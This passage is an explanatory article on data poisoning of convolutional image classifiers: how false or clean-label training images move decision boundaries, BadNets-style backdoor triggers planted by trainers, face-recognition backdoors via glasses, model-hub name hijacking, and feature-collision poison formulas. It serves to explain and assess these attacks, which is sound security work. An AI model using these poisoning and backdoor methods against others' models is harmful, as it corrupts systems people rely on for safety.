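# Data poisoning of convolutional neural networks and of the cloud platforms that train them

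## How training data shapes an image classifier, and how poisoning misleads it

Data poisoning means adding or altering examples in a machine-learning system's training data so that the trained system errs in a way the attacker wants. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, especially convolutional neural networks (CNNs), long the standard design for software that recognises what a picture shows. An organisation that wants a CNN can collect labelled photographs and upload them to a cloud service from Google, Microsoft or Amazon, which trains the classifier for it.

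Those photographs can come from almost anywhere. Ordinary computer security uses firewalls, passwords and encryption to keep outsiders away, but people who assemble training sets often collect material from anonymous and unverified sources on the web. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), opens with this contrast. How an outsider can exploit this depends on how a classifier learns from labelled pictures.

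### From pixels to a label

A greyscale digital image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, usually running from 0 for black to 255 for white. A CNN passes small filters over this grid, and each filter is a smaller grid of numbers. For example, a 3-by-3 filter might have −1 all down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. At every position, the computer multiplies each filter number by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is 0 over an evenly grey patch and 3 × 255 = 765 over a patch with black pixels on the left and white ones on the right, so this filter detects vertical edges.

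Training sets the numbers in the filters, so nobody has to write them by hand. Later layers apply more filters to the output of earlier ones, combining edges into corners and textures, and eventually into patterns such as a wheel or an ear. The network ends up reducing the image to a list of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features. The last step multiplies the features by another set of numbers to get a score for each class, then turns the scores into probabilities, such as 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fish". The numbers in the filters and in this last step are the network's weights, and a network of ordinary size has millions of them.

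The features can be treated as coordinates, so that images with similar features lie close together. The last step divides this space between the classes along a decision boundary, and poisoning works by moving that boundary. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), groups CNNs with much simpler methods, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, because all of them learn only a decision boundary.

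### How each example pulls on the weights

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. For image classifiers, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled class. If a picture is labelled "dog" and the network gave "dog" a probability of 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.30.

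The gradient of the loss records, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a short way in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

The computer does this for one small batch of images at a time and goes through the whole training set many times. The gradient for a batch is the average of the gradients for its images, so each image shifts the weights slightly every time its batch is processed, and the trained network is the result of all these shifts.

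With the loss above, the strength of the pull on a class's score is the difference between the probability the network gave that class and the target set by the label (1 for the labelled class, 0 for the rest). If the network gives a picture of a dog a probability of 0.9 for "dog", the correct label pulls the "dog" score up with a strength of 0.1. Labelling the same picture "fish" pulls that score down with a strength of 0.9, nine times as hard. The calculation is the same whether the label is correct or false. Attackers can also poison training without false labels. Goldblum and colleagues describe attacks that choose images whose gradients point the same way as the gradient of the attacker's objective, so that the victim's ordinary training steps also advance that objective.

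How much a training image can influence a network depends on where training starts. When a network is trained from scratch, its weights begin as random numbers and the collected images determine all of them. Fine-tuning adapts a network already trained on a large general collection to a new task, using a smaller dataset. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, describes the common form of fine-tuning, in which the filters stay fixed and only the last step changes. The attacker then has fewer weights to influence, but may be able to download the same public network and see in advance which features it computes for any image, which helps considerably.

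A customer of a cloud training service sees very little of the training process. Typically she uploads images sorted by label, chooses a few settings and waits. The service selects the architecture, may start from a network that the provider trained earlier, holds some images back to estimate accuracy, and returns a model that she can query over the internet. An attacker can get images into the customer's collection, or he can be the provider or break into its systems. Cinà and colleagues treat attacks through the provider as a separate scenario, outsourced training, in which the user supplies data, gets a model back and can check only its performance on images she kept for the purpose.

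### A boundary that moves

A one-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Suppose each item has a single feature. Ten items of class A lie between 1 and 3 and average 2, while ten items of class B lie between 7 and 9 and average 8. The classifier puts its boundary halfway between the two averages, at 5, so it assigns a new item at 5.5 to class B.

An attacker who wants that item classified as A adds three items at 8 and labels them A. Class A now has thirteen members, and its centre moves to (10 × 2 + 3 × 8) / 13 = 3.38. The boundary moves to (3.38 + 8) / 2 = 5.69, so the item at 5.5 is now classified as A. All twenty original items are still classified correctly, so an owner who tested the classifier on clean data like the originals would measure perfect accuracy both before and after the attack.

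Other choices of poison give other results.

| Items added, all labelled A | Share of training set | Centre of A | Boundary | Item at 5.5 | Original items misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 2.00 | 5.00 | B | none |
| two at 8 | 9% | 3.00 | 5.50 | on the line | none |
| three at 8 | 13% | 3.38 | 5.69 | A | none |
| one at 20 | 5% | 3.64 | 5.82 | A | none |
| twenty-five at 8 | 56% | 6.29 | 7.14 | A | any B below 7.14 |

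A single item placed far out, at 20, moves the boundary more than three at 8 do, though anyone who plotted the data would notice it. Doing general damage takes more poison than flipping one item that is already near the boundary. To move the boundary to 7, the lower edge of class B, the attacker needs twenty items at 8, which make up half of the enlarged training set, or three at 20. A single item at 20 was enough to flip the item at 5.5.

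The figures from the toy example do not apply to a CNN, because a CNN does not average class centres and its boundary curves through a space with very many dimensions. This flexibility gives the attacker some advantages that the toy example lacks, since poisoning can shift the boundary around one image without moving it elsewhere.

### What the attacker wants, and what he controls

Researchers group poisoning attacks by their goal. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy. NIST classes it as an availability attack because a classifier that makes enough errors is unusable. Cinà and colleagues illustrate it with a road sign classifier, where the attacker's added training samples rotate the decision boundary until the model classifies stop signs as speed limit signs. NIST notes that an owner who monitors accuracy and similar measures will usually detect this kind of poisoning.

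Targeted poisoning, like the three added items above, makes the model misclassify one or a few chosen, unaltered images without changing the rest of its behaviour. A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model err whenever a chosen mark, the trigger, appears in the input. In the simplest version, the attacker puts a small patch on some training images and gives them all the label he wants. The network learns to associate the patch with that label and then assigns the label to any image with the patch. Accuracy on clean images can stay high in both cases, so a good test score is poor evidence that nobody has tampered with the data.

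An attacker who controls the labels can write false ones. According to NIST, this is effective enough in targeted attacks that most research on targeted poisoning assumes the attacker cannot control the labels. That assumption is realistic when the victim collects images from outside and has its own staff label them. Without control of the labels, the attacker can use a clean-label attack, in which every poison image (a training image that the attacker has added or altered) still carries the label a human would give it.

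The poison budget is the share of the training set that the attacker controls. Cinà and colleagues count anything up to 10% as small in their catalogue of attacks. Ten percent of a thousand photographs is a hundred, but ten percent of a web collection of a hundred million is ten million, so a percentage that is easy to poison in a small set can be infeasible in a large one.

Poisoning also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box setting, the attacker has full knowledge of the training data, the architecture and the training procedure. Researchers use this setting to find the worst case and don't claim that it is typical. In a black-box setting, the attacker sees neither the architecture nor the training procedure of the victim model, the network that somebody else will train on the poisoned data. An outsider attacking a commercial cloud service is in this position. The attacker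 can still train a separate network, called a surrogate model, prepare poison images on it and hope that they also work on the victim model. Most black-box poisoning relies on this transfer, according to Cinà and colleagues. How well it holds up is one of the main points in dispute.

### Poisoning and evasion

News stories about stickers that fool a self-driving car, or glasses that fool a face scanner, usually concern evasion. In evasion, the attacker does not interfere with training but alters the input to a finished model, often by a change too small for a person to notice, until the model gives a wrong answer. In poisoning, the attacker alters the training data, and the input that the model later gets wrong can be ordinary. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) explicitly assumes in its poisoning experiments that the attacker does not alter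 the test data.

Researchers at the University of Maryland give an example of why an attacker would take the extra trouble to poison training data. Staff at a security gate can tell people to take off their hats and sunglasses, which rules out most disguises. An attacker may also want the system to misidentify a traveller who does not know about the plan and will not wear anything special for the camera. Evasion fails in both situations because the attacker cannot change the picture that the camera takes. Poisoning could still work if the attacker had already got poisoned images into the training set.

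Backdoor attacks combine poisoning and evasion. The attacker needs control of the training data to plant the rule and of the later input to display the trigger, and NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require both. In an evasion attack, the attacker has to prepare each input he wants the model to misclassify, whereas a poisoned decision boundary stays in place until someone retrains the model. Systems that retrain regularly on data collected in use give an attacker repeated chances to poison them.

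### Before deep learning

Poisoning attacks date back to at least March 2004, although NIST and Cinà and colleagues both place the first ones in 2006, in computer security. *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (Stern, Mason and Shepherd, 2004) describes the poisoning of a spam filter of the kind that learns from its user which words indicate junk. Stern, Mason and Shepherd inserted about a hundred common English words into every spam message in a public collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. A filter trained on the altered collection learned to treat everyday words as signs of spam. Its precision, the proportion of messages it marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%, and in a better version of the filter from 94.5% to 84.5%. For the first version, these figures imply that the filter rejected roughly 235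 legitimate messages, up from fewer than 90.

The authors did not think it an immediate danger. The biggest spammers would all have had to take part, and any who cheated would have got more of their own mail through. Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed the published attacks in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* and similarly concluded that they were real but either impractical or easy to defeat. Some of them were evasion attacks that had been called poisoning, including his own 2004 method for finding words that would get a message past a filter. He also tried a true poisoning attack, flooding a self-training filter with junk messages of one random word each. It took 341,700 of them to get 101 ordinary spam messages delivered.

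In 2008, four years after the first report, a study by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made poisoning look much easier. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* describes attacks on SpamBayes, a popular free filter, using messages that contained whole dictionaries. Adding 101 such messages to a training set of 10,000, about 1%, made the filter misclassify so much legitimate mail that it would have been useless to most users. A second attack aimed to block one particular message, such as a rival's bid for a contract. With 300 poison messages and only 30% of the target's words guessed correctly, this attack changed how the filter classified 60% of targets.

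The 1% figure understates the size of the attack, as the paper concedes, because dictionaries are long. At 2% of the messages, the strongest practical version contained over six times as many words as all the genuine mail together. Mason (2008), who co-wrote the 2004 report, said in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, that the method was very similar to his own and that he had not seen spammers use it.

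Poisoning research moved towards images in 2012 with an attack on support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary between two classes so as to leave the widest possible gap. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, trained these classifiers on 100 examples to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. Their attack copies an image of one digit, gives it the other digit's label, and then changes its pixels step by step. At each step, it calculates how the trained boundary would respond to a small change in the image, then changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the error on a separate set of digits. This is gradient ascent, which changes the data to increase the loss that training reduces by adjusting the weights.

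In the runs that Biggio and colleagues show, one altered image with a false label raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%, much higher than with the false label alone. The altered 7 began to look like a 1. The attacker in these experiments knew the learning method and the complete training set, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic. With only 100 training examples, the results also varied considerably between runs.

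Poisoning attacks were harder to design for CNNs than for support vector machines. A support vector machine has an exact solution, so an attacker can calculate how it will react to a new training point. A deep network is trained in many thousands of small steps, and the attacker has to approximate their combined effect. Cinà and colleagues date the first targeted and backdoor attacks to 2017, and people have drawn different conclusions from the work since then. Some conclude that whoever trains a network can corrupt it, because a customer who checks the finished model's accuracy will not come across a rule that only a secret trigger activates. Others conclude that an outsider with no role in the training needs only a few altered images, and the Maryland researchers say that one is sometimes enough. Sceptics reply that laboratory results overstate the danger, because many experiments give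 the attacker knowledge of the victim's network, or a training procedure that suits the attack, which he could not count on elsewhere.

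## Backdoors planted by whoever trains the network

The argument that whoever trains a network can corrupt it comes mainly from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) of New York University. They explain that training a large CNN took weeks of computing on many processors, which few companies owned, so people often paid a cloud provider to do it or adapted a network that somebody else had trained. Google's Cloud Machine Learning Engine let users upload a model and its training data to be trained in the cloud, Microsoft offered Azure Batch AI Training, and Amazon supplied a prebuilt virtual machine with deep learning software for its rented computers. Demand seems to have been high. Two days before the 2017 deadline of NIPS, the largest machine learning research conference, the price of one large Amazon machine reached $144 an hour, the most Amazon's system allowed.

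Gu and colleagues trained the backdoored networks themselves, as a dishonest provider would, without attacking any of these services. They then measured whether a customer's usual checks would expose the backdoors. Their results show what a provider could do to a customer, but they are not evidence that Google, Microsoft or Amazon has ever done it, or that an outsider could break into one of these companies and do it there.

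### What the customer can check

In the outsourced version of the attack, the user sends the trainer a description of the architecture she wants, down to the number and size of the layers, along with her training images. She has held some labelled images back, and she accepts the weights he returns only if

accuracy on the held-out images ≥ a*

where a* is a target she has set in advance. It might come from experience, from her contract with the trainer, or from a simpler model that she trained in-house.

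The trainer needs the network to meet an accuracy target on held-out images he has not seen. He also wants every input with his trigger to get a different answer from the one an honestly trained network would give. He can choose that answer, such as having every stop sign with the trigger classified as a speed limit sign, or accept any wrong one. He can add images with false labels, change the step size, set weights by hand, or do anything else during training, as long as the network has the required architecture and meets the accuracy target.

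A larger validation set would not expose the backdoor unless some of its photographs contained the trigger. Gu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier attack on collaborative training, in which poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify a whole class 99% of the time. A validation set would have exposed that attack immediately.

### How poisoned examples write a rule into fixed weights

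To plant a backdoor, the trainer has to find weights that make the user's network detect the trigger as well as give normal answers to other inputs. The more obvious design adds a second network that looks only for the trigger and a final layer that overrides the normal answer when the trigger is present. The trainer can't use that design because the user specified the architecture and would see the extra parts.

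Gu and colleagues found such weights by adding copies of training images to the training set, each with the trigger and a false label. For example, a photograph of a stop sign and a copy with a yellow square, labelled "speed limit", share almost all their features, and the two labels push the weights on those features in opposite directions. Only the copy has the feature that responds to a yellow square. In the network's last layer, the gradient for a weight is the error in the class probability multiplied by the value of the feature. Clean pictures, where the yellow-square feature is 0, therefore do not reduce the weight that links it to "speed limit", while the poisoned copies keep increasing it.

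Suppose, for illustration, that there are only two classes and the shared features give "stop" a score 4 points higher than "speed limit". The usual conversion to probabilities makes that 98% for "stop". If the yellow-square feature adds 8 points to "speed limit", the altered sign is classified as a speed limit with a probability of 98%, while the clean sign is still classified as "stop" with a probability of 98%. Both pictures have a low loss, so ordinary training moves the weights towards this arrangement without further help from the attacker.

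A real CNN also has to learn a feature that responds to the trigger. Gu and colleagues found that some first-layer filters in their digit classifiers had become trigger detectors. Their traffic sign networks had no such filters, perhaps because signs and stickers appear in the photographs at many sizes and angles. However, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of those networks became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

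Besides adding poisoned examples, the researchers had to change the step size or the batch size in some of the digit runs before the training error settled. These changes require control of the training, which an outsider who only supplies pictures does not have.

### Handwritten digits

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and an ordinary CNN that classified 99.5% of them correctly. The two triggers were a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. That corner is always dark in the original images, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident. This makes the attack easier than it would be with natural photographs.

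The researchers tried all 90 attacks that make the network read one digit as another. With the single pixel as the trigger, the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell slightly. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of the digits with the bright pixel. In a harder version, the trigger made the network read each digit as the next one up, so that it labeled a 3 as a 4. The network gave the intended wrong answer for more than 99% of digits with the trigger, and its average error on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor.

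Poison images made up a large share of the data in these runs. Gu and colleagues report that the attack succeeded even when they were 10% of the training set, and that adding more made the backdoor more reliable but somewhat increased the error on clean images. A malicious provider has no reason to keep the share small, since nobody else sees the training data.

### The stop sign

The second experiment used 8,612 photographs, taken from cars, of three classes of US traffic signs: stop signs, speed limit signs and warning signs. The network was Faster R-CNN, which uses a CNN to find objects in a photograph and then classify them. The triggers were three stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The researchers digitally pasted the stickers onto the signs in the training photographs, scaling them to fit each sign, and relabelled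 the altered stop signs as speed limit signs.

| Network | Accuracy on clean signs | Stop signs with sticker read as speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| honest | 90.0% | not measured |
| yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The yellow square lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points, which is the basis for the claim of a loss under 1%, and the bomb lowered it by 2.9 points. These averages hide larger losses in individual classes. The baseline network, trained without a backdoor, recognised 88.3% of clean speed limit signs, compared with 82.9% for the yellow-square network and 76.3% for the bomb network. A user who had the baseline figures for each class might have become suspicious, though she would probably have blamed the training data first.

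Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. Their network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence, which is the probability it assigned to that label for this one picture. Over the test images, the yellow square had a success rate of 90.3%, and no sticker had a success rate as high as 95%. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Poison Machine Learning Engines* says the network misread such signs "with 95% accuracy", a figure that seems to come from this photograph.

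In a variant of the attack, the trigger made the network output any wrong class. Accuracy on signs with the yellow square dropped to 1.3%. A network without the backdoor also did worse on these pictures, at 82.0% compared with 90.0% on clean signs, so a small part of the drop comes from the sticker covering part of the sign. The variant also reduced the backdoored network's accuracy on clean signs more than the original attack did, to 86.4%.

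### A backdoor that survives retraining

Many users download a trained network and fine-tune it on their own pictures instead of outsourcing the training. The third experiment tested whether a backdoor would survive this. The imagined victim downloads the US traffic sign network and adapts it to sort Swedish signs into five classes. She keeps the convolutional layers unchanged and trains the three layers after them from scratch, using only clean Swedish photographs. The backdoor can no longer force a particular answer, since the old classes are gone, but it can still cause errors.

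| Swedish network | Clean signs | Signs with trigger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| from an honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% | 2.5 |
| from the backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |
| trigger neurons amplified 10 times | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 |
| trigger neurons amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 |
| trigger neurons amplified 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 |

The backdoor survived because the neurons that respond to the trigger sit in the layers she did not retrain. Without further work by the attacker, the trigger lowered the Swedish network's accuracy by 13.3 points, to 8.6 points below that of a network without the backdoor on the same signs. The widely quoted loss of 25% comes from a stronger version of the attack, in which the attacker multiplies the weights leading into the trigger neurons by 20 before publishing the US network. The Swedish network then classifies 45.1%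 of triggered signs correctly, 25.1 points below the network without the backdoor.

That step needs direct access to the weights, so an attacker couldn't do it by poisoning data alone. It also lowers clean accuracy by 4.4 points compared with the honestly trained network. The victim may not notice, because she has no honestly trained version to compare hers with and might attribute a Swedish classifier's 68% accuracy to a hard dataset.

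### How people downloaded networks in 2017

Gu and colleagues then checked how easily an attacker could get such a network to users. They looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pre-trained models. It was a wiki page with links to 39 models. Each link led to a short description with a download address and usually a SHA1 hash, a fingerprint computed from the file. If anyone alters the file, the fingerprint no longer matches.

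An attacker could edit the wiki and add his own model with a valid hash. He could also break into the server that held somebody else's model, or swap the file during an unencrypted download. Caffe's own download script checked the hash, but people who fetched files by hand might not, and 22 of the descriptions had no hash. One popular model's published hash did not match its file. The model had 49 stars and 24 user comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspected that the author had updated the model and forgotten the hash, but the case suggests that tampering would also have gone unnoticed. Other software could convert Caffe models into its own format, so a bad model could have spread beyond Caffe's users.

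### A few images and no control of training

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), from a group at Berkeley, drops the assumption that the attacker trains the network. The attacker knows neither the architecture nor the training data, and can only slip a few labelled pictures into the training set. In the paper's example, an insider on the team that gathers photographs for a company's face recognition door lock wants the system to mistake him for a colleague with access to more rooms.

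They tested this on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos. In the attack that took the least effort, they made five copies of one photograph of a face, added slight random noise and labelled them as somebody else. In all 10 trials, the trained network gave that false name to other noisy copies of the photograph. Its accuracy on other faces was almost unchanged, at about 97.5% to 97.9%. The trials do not show whether the network would also misidentify a new photograph of the same person.

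A second attack used glasses as the trigger, so that anyone wearing them would pass as the chosen person. With 57 poison images, each a face with a pair of glasses pasted on, it worked around 90% of the time. The attacker could also paste the glasses on at 20% opacity, which made them hard for a person to see, and later wear the glasses normally. With 57 of these fainter images, the attack worked over 90% of the time for purple sunglasses but 7% of the time for large black-framed reading glasses. The researchers needed about ten times as many images for the reading glasses to get a result similar to that for the sunglasses. They guess that sunglasses cover more of the face and so give the network more to learn from.

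The collection has about 470 pictures per person on average, so adding 57 poisoned images would make them around a tenth of everything labelled with the target's name, though only about one in ten thousand of the collection's roughly 600,000 pictures. The training procedure also drew the same number of pictures for each person in every pass through the data. The poison's share of the target's pictures therefore mattered far more than its share of the whole collection.

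Chen and colleagues also tried real glasses on five friends, photographing each from five angles. To test each friend, they trained the network on photographs of the other four plus some digitally edited faces. After 40 poison images, the sunglasses fooled the network from every angle for two of the five friends, but for the other three, even 200 images weren't enough to do so. The reading glasses were less effective, but after 80 poison images each person wearing them could fool the network from at least one angle.

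Fine-tuning gave the victim some protection, though not much. When the researchers retrained only the last layer of a public face recognition network, five copies of one photograph were still enough. The sunglasses attack needed 230 images to get above 90%.

The attacker in the Berkeley study still chooses the labels on his pictures, so this is not a clean-label attack. Within the study's limits, though, anyone who can add files to the training collection could plant a backdoor, not only whoever runs the training.

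### Anderson's reply

Hyrum Anderson, then technical director of data science at the security company Endgame, gave a sensible response to the New York paper in 2017. He told SecurityWeek that the possibility of the attack "isn't really up for debate" but that its danger was debatable. He thought most practitioners either trained their own models or used "one of a few trusted sources, like Google or Microsoft or Amazon". He considered the attack hard to carry out against people who used only these options and had good reason to trust them.

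He could imagine one route, in which an attacker intercepts the data and the model description on their way to the cloud, trains a backdoored network and sends it back in place of the real one. This would take both a sophisticated break-in and a sophisticated machine learning attack. He advised training in-house or using trusted providers, and attacking one's own model relentlessly to find its weaknesses.

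Anderson's reply depends on what counts as a trusted trainer. A large cloud company has a lot to lose if customers catch it selling corrupted networks, and a dishonest employee would have to get past its internal controls. The New York experiments don't address either obstacle, because they assume a trainer who wants to cheat. Anderson also leaves out half of the paper, since someone who downloads a network from a stranger has no trusted trainer. Training in-house doesn't help against the Berkeley insider either, because the insider works for the victim.

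### Malicious models on public repositories

The malicious models that researchers counted in 2025 and 2026 were uploads to public repositories, and none came from a customer's training job at Google, Microsoft or Amazon. Anderson's reply is right on that point, but the same cloud companies now also distribute models made by third parties.

Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both let customers deploy models from Hugging Face, a website where people share trained models. The cloud catalogues looked these models up by the author's account name and the model's name. If the author deleted the account, somebody else could register the name and upload a different model under it. SecurityWeek reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, did this with a model that Vertex AI still listed as verified and got access to the environment in which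 Google's service ran it. The attack also worked on Azure AI Foundry. Google has since begun to scan daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist, according to SC Media.

Their model contained hostile code, and the demonstration was not about the model's answers. But whoever controls an abandoned name can upload any file under it, including a CNN with a backdoor in its weights. A customer who relied on Google's name would have received a stranger's model, which Anderson's condition was supposed to rule out.

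Counts of bad models on Hugging Face vary widely with the definition. The security firm Protect AI scanned more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them (The Next Web, 2026). Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, counted much more strictly, by running each model in isolation and recording what it did to the computer. Of 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, 41 were malicious, or about one in 2,600, and only two of these were what they call real-world malware. One of the two was downloaded 108 times in three days before they flagged it. They found no malicious models among 40,000 on two other platforms. When they continued on Hugging Face until 19 August, they found 105 more malicious models among 224,164.

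False alarms explain part of the gap between these counts. In a sample of 10,000 models, existing scanners together flagged 565, and a manual check confirmed eight of them.

More importantly for CNNs, nearly all of this concerns a different attack. Many models come as pickle files, which can contain commands that the computer runs when it opens them. An attacker can use these commands to steal passwords or take over the machine. A BadNet's file contains ordinary weights, and the program that loads it performs the same multiplications as it would for a clean network. Ali and Case's method detects harmful actions on the computer, so it would not flag a BadNet. A safer file format that stores only numbers would not remove the backdoor, because the backdoor is in the numbers.

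Some scanners have a category for backdoors. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT ONNX 200* describes a warning for models with an extra path in their architecture that a trigger can activate. Gu and colleagues rejected this design, which adds a second network, because the user would see it. A BadNet has no extra path for a scanner to find. The warning also isn't proof of malice. Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* records that in July 2026 the scanner gave it, with the verdict "Suspicious", to a model published under the name of the chip company Nvidia.

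So a low count from the scans is weak evidence that few backdoored CNNs are in circulation. There may be very few, since a criminal can use hostile code at once, whereas a backdoored classifier is useful only if the victim deploys it somewhere the attacker can show it the trigger. But backdoored CNNs might also exist without anyone finding them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) claims to prove, under standard assumptions in computing theory, that a supplier can hide a backdoor in a pre-trained CNN so that no practical test can detect it.

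Some of the habits that worried Gu and colleagues in 2017 persist. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database had flagged. They found 3,757 (22.1%) in 5,040 projects, although the most frequently used was a harmless test model from Hugging Face itself. Another 419 models were fine-tuned versions of flagged ones. In a closer study of 817 projects, none of the recurring ways of loading a model included a check of its hash or origin. Of the 289 flagged models in that study, 237 had the pickle problem or a similar one, 59 had unsafe operations that run when the model is used, and none had a backdoor warning.

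A hash check would have stopped Unit 42's swap if the catalogue had recorded the original file's hash. It would not detect a backdoor that the publisher had planted before computing the hash.

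## How correctly labelled images can poison a network

The backdoor attacks of 2017 needed false labels, which an outsider who only posts pictures on the web can't assign. Between 2018 and 2020, a group based mainly at the University of Maryland developed clean-label attacks for this kind of attacker.

In these targeted attacks, the attacker wants the network to assign one image, the target, to a class he chooses. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who wants his own bag to pass as safe in a security system that classifies images of luggage.

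The attacker also has to make sure that his training images still visibly match their labels. Most of these attacks therefore keep to a perturbation bound, which is the most that any pixel in a poison image may change on a scale from 0 to 255. With a bound of 8, a pixel can change from 100 to anything between 92 and 108.

### A dog with the features of a fish

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, began with a victim who retrains only the last layer of a public network. The attacker does not know the victim's training pictures, but he can download the same network. He takes the target t, say a photograph of a fish, and an ordinary photograph b of a dog, called the base image. He then looks for a picture that resembles the dog to a person but has the features of the fish:

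poison image = the picture x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

f(x) is the list of features that the network computes from x just before its last layer. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The first term is small when the picture has nearly the same features as the fish, and the second is small when its pixels are nearly those of the dog. β sets how much the resemblance to the dog counts.

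Both terms can be small at once because a picture has so many pixels. For example, suppose a feature adds 5,000 pixel values and subtracts another 5,000. Raising each pixel in the first group by only 2 and lowering each pixel in the second by 2 increases the feature by 20,000. To find a suitable picture, the computer repeatedly changes the pixels slightly to bring the features closer to those of the fish, then moves the picture part of the way back towards the original dog.

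A person labels the altered image "dog", correctly, but its features lie among those of the fish images. To fit that label, the victim's training moves the boundary so that the image falls on the dog side. The real fish, which has almost the same features, usually ends up on the dog side too. Shafahi and colleagues call this a feature collision.

They tested the attack on InceptionV3, a public network, with a training set of 900 dog images and 900 fish images. They ran it 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single poison image, and it worked every time. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The retrained networks gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%. Accuracy on other pictures, 99.5% before the attack, fell by 0.2 points on average and by 0.4 at worst. The attack still worked every time with a perturbation bound of 2, too small a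 change to notice by eye.

One image was enough partly because the training set was small. The last layer had 2,048 weights to adjust and only 1,801 pictures to fit, including the poison. With more weights than pictures, training can satisfy every label, even an outlier's. In these runs, the boundary turned by 23 degrees on average to fit the one poisoned picture of a dog. With a million pictures and the same 2,048 weights, training might well leave that picture on the wrong side of the boundary. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate is not generally possible in fine-tuning. But people fine-tune because they have little data, so a training set this small is realistic.

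### When the filters change too

The collision exists only in the features of one particular network. If the victim also retrains the filters, f changes and may no longer give the dog and the fish similar features.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. They started with a small CNN that they had already trained, then trained all its layers further. This is fine-tuning, because the weights do not start at random, though they call it end-to-end training. The target image showed an aeroplane and the poison image showed a frog.

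The attack with a single frog failed. Before retraining, the frog and the aeroplane had almost the same features. During retraining, the network's early filters changed so that the frog's features moved back among those of other frogs, while the aeroplane's stayed among those of other aeroplanes. The boundary between the two classes hardly moved. In effect, the attacker had found a flaw in the filters, and retraining on the frog corrected it.

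To get round this, the researchers used about 50 poison images, each made from a different base image, and laid a faint copy of the target over each at 30% opacity. Because the poison images then contain the target, the network can't easily learn to separate them from it. The attack made the network misread birds as dogs about 60% of the time and aeroplanes as frogs 53% of the time. It succeeded 70% of the time on the 50 aeroplanes that the network had been least sure about. The attack failed when the researchers left out the overlay, the variety of base images or the feature collision.

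The overlay can change an image so much that "clean label" describes it less well. At 30% opacity, a black pixel under a white part of the target rises from 0 to about 76, while later work commonly limits changes to 8 or 16. Shafahi and colleagues admit that the frog images made for aeroplane targets did not always look clean, although someone who had not seen the target might not recognise the flaw.

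Networks trained from scratch are harder still to attack, because they start with no stable features in which a poison image could collide with the target. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, later tried feature-collision poison on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, and it failed at every poison budget they tested.

### Surrounding the target

Even when the victim keeps the filters fixed, the attack may fail if the attacker doesn't know which network she uses. He can make the dog collide with the fish in the feature space of his own surrogate model, but another network computes different features, which may place the two pictures some distance apart. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) addressed this by surrounding the target in feature space with several poison images, which don't have to be very close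 to it.

An example with a single feature shows why this can work better. Suppose the target lies at 5 and the attacker's two poison images lie at 5.1 and 5.2. The victim's network can still put its boundary at 5.05 and classify all three images correctly, even though the poison images are very close to the target. If the poison images lie at 2 and 9 instead, no single boundary can put both on one side and the target on the other.

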